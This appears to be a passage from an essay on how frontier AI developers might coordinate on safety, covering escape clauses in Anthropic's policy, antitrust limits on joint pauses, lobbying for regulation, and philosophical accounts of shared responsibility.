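The broader escape clause was a weakening, as people usually say. It was also useful in a prisoner's dilemma, because it showed rivals that they could not race ahead while Anthropic waited. But it gave Anthropic a bad incentive. Williams and Freund point out that a company that wants to use such a clause has a reason to argue that going ahead adds little risk, even when it adds a lot.

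The 2026 policy also changed what Anthropic does by default when it is unsure what its rivals are doing. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. The policy used to favour caution in such cases but now favours going ahead, though Anthropic has promised to keep some safeguards regardless.

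The strong-rivals clause is demanding because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. With five competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, the clause would apply only 33 per cent of the time. If it required evidence from only three of the five, as the contract with a threshold of four would, it would apply 94 per cent of the time. Anthropic would then sometimes have to hold back while one or two competitors raced, so it might reasonably want to exclude any competitor that was far ahead.

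The matching clause resembles a shop's promise to match any lower price. Such promises can discourage competitors from cutting prices, because the cuts win them no customers. Similarly, a developer that improves its safeguards to attract business would gain less if Anthropic soon had them too, but one that wants to reduce the total risk would gain more, since its work would also protect Anthropic's users.

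### A promise that its maker can rewrite

Critics object that none of these clauses binds Anthropic, because it can change them. Anthropic lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth followed in July. Changes don't need the agreement of any rival, customer or government. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission.

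In the prisoner's dilemma, this objection undermines one half of a conditional promise. Rivals can easily believe that A will race if they race, because racing is then in A's interest. They have more reason to doubt that A will stay careful if they are careful, since A could get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its word. The promise is believable only if A would lose more than that one point by breaking it. Damage to its reputation might be enough. Williams and Freund report that some people trust Anthropic's commitments less since the company revised its policy in 2026, but the risk of losing that trust didn't stop the company from making the revision.

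A developer can make its promises harder to withdraw. It could deposit money with a third party that keeps it if the developer breaks its word, or sign a contract that an outsider can enforce. Williams and Freund suggest easier steps for Anthropic, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board's approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Even under California's law, developers can amend their published frameworks if they explain why. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, and its more ambitious promises about competitors remain voluntary.

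### What competitors may agree on

A binding contract between developers would largely answer the critics, but it could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

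Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each developer decides for itself to pause, even under public pressure, there is no agreement and so little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests determine when they must all pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement but still works much like a joint restriction. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest. Felstead observes that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove that an agreement existed.

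Developers accused of breaking antitrust law may not be able to defend themselves by citing safety. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

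On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

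Competition lawyers see more room for other kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. For instance, the Department of Justice can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

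The companies seem unlikely to get a broad exemption soon. They asked Congress and federal regulators for one that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The contract with six firms is therefore a more practical model for a shared safeguard, such as a testing standard, than for a coordinated slowdown.

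### Asking for a law

A law can limit how fast AI developers move without any agreement between competitors. Felstead notes that developers who stop because a statute requires it are plainly not conspiring. American courts have long held that competitors may generally lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. So developers can jointly ask Congress to require a pause, even if agreeing among themselves to pause might break antitrust law.

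The heads of three leading developers want different laws. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that can block a model's release. Demis Hassabis prefers a body that the industry funds and the government oversees, with voluntary reviews at first. Sam Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Anthropic's June proposal would require a risk report at least every six months and at least one independent evaluator. The company also suggested assigning evaluators to developers, so that no developer could pick the most lenient one (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

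Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, since either could solve a collective action problem. But an exemption would let the companies write the terms, so a company gives better evidence of its sincerity by supporting a law that somebody else writes.

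Williams and Freund argue from Anthropic's own reasoning that if the company believes only strong regulation can solve the collective action problem, and that existing regulation is too weak, it should campaign harder for stronger rules. In early 2026 they thought it wasn't campaigning as hard as this reasoning required, though they acknowledged the difficult political climate. Karnofsky had said that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. That is a reason to expect lobbying to achieve little, but also a reason not to drop a safeguard in the hope that a law will soon replace it.

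Anthropic has published more ambitious proposals since then, although the Center for AI Safety accuses it of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic also accepts a version of the inference in its policy. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks, it must report what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve that report. Anthropic therefore can't consistently use the collective action problem to treat a risk as outside its work, because its rules require it to do more in response to that problem.

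Acting alone can do at least as much good as lobbying. In Gan's model of three labs, a lab that adopts the safer pace by itself achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. To do as much good by lobbying, it would have to raise the chance of such a rule by 27 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one company. But lobbying costs far less than slowing down, so a developer that won't slow down has little excuse for not lobbying.

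### Responsibility without fault

Whether a developer *ought* to do any of this is a moral question. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that people can be responsible for a harm even if they didn't cause it through any fault of their own. Under the common view that responsibility requires such fault, often no one would be responsible for a structural risk. Young's example is Sandy, a mother of two who has to move when the owner sells her building. Sandy needs a car to get to work from anywhere she can afford, and after paying for it she can't afford the three months' rent that a new landlord wants in advance. She may become homeless, although everyone she dealt with acted lawfully and within accepted norms.

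Young argues that everyone who takes part in the processes behind such an injustice shares a responsibility to change them. This responsibility is forward-looking, so it doesn't depend on guilt for past harm, and people can fulfil it only by acting together. How much each should do depends on their power over the processes, their benefit from them, their interest in changing them and their ability to organise. A leading AI developer has considerable power over how businesses use AI, profits from that use, and can easily contact the few other companies like it. On Young's view, it would have to do far more than one of its users.

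Martha Nussbaum objected in the book's foreword that Young lets people off too lightly, because someone who ignores a forward-looking duty for long enough eventually deserves blame. By this reasoning, an AI developer might be blameless for the race it joined but not for years of doing nothing to end it. A more basic difficulty is that Young wrote about existing injustices, whereas gradual disempowerment is mostly a prediction. Preventing an injustice seems at least as important as repairing one, but a developer can reasonably give less weight to a harm that may never happen.

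Other philosophers reach similar conclusions without Young's theory. In a 1970 paper, Virginia Held imagined strangers who could free a man from a collapsed building together but can't agree how. She argued that they can be responsible for failing to find a way to decide, even though none of them can free him alone. Elizabeth Cripps, in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), argues that helping to bring about a fair joint scheme takes priority over doing what the scheme would require of you. Even Sinnott-Armstrong, who accepts something like step 3 and sees nothing wrong with a Sunday drive, thinks motorists are obliged to get their governments to act on climate change.

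### How much to ask of one company

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A developer can't pass a law or make its rivals sign a contract, so it has no duty to do either. But it can draft the contract, publish what it knows and support a bill, and a duty to try requires only some chance of success. A developer has no such duty if its efforts wouldn't change the chance of joint action, which may be true of a small company that nobody listens to. That seems unlikely for a company whose chief executive can prompt a public reply from his main rival within a day.

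A more serious reply is that companies should make products and elected governments should set the rules. Karpf, who doesn't want the industry to police itself, argues that regulation shapes which uses of a technology the market rewards, so nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. On this view, a company that works hard to shape the law may do harm, because it will favour rules that suit it. But this objection applies only to some ways of promoting collective action, such as writing the bill. A developer could still give legislators evidence and not oppose rules that would cost it money.

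Governments also depend on developers for information. A labour ministry can't easily see how often companies let an AI agent's decision stand without checking it, but the agent's developer may be able to measure this across thousands of customers. If the developer published the figures while protecting its customers' privacy, legislators could see how far people were handing over control and decide whether to make unchecked decisions more expensive. The developer could do this without its rivals' permission or an antitrust waiver. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. If he is right, a developer that waits for governments to notice a problem may wait too long.

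Moving first can put a company at a disadvantage, which is a good reason not to demand every sacrifice from one company. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that nobody has to do more than their fair share to make up for others who fail to do theirs. But a company that signs an assurance contract gives up little if too few others sign, and supporting a law that binds everyone doesn't put one company at a disadvantage. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause by one developer than against an offer to pause together.

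Even offering to cooperate can bring legal costs, as the lawsuit over the slowdown shows. A government that wants developers to cooperate could reduce those costs by stating which kinds of cooperation it allows. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) says that developers in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver. In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect work on AI safety. A developer that says it cannot act alone could at least tell these agencies precisely what it wants to do with other developers.
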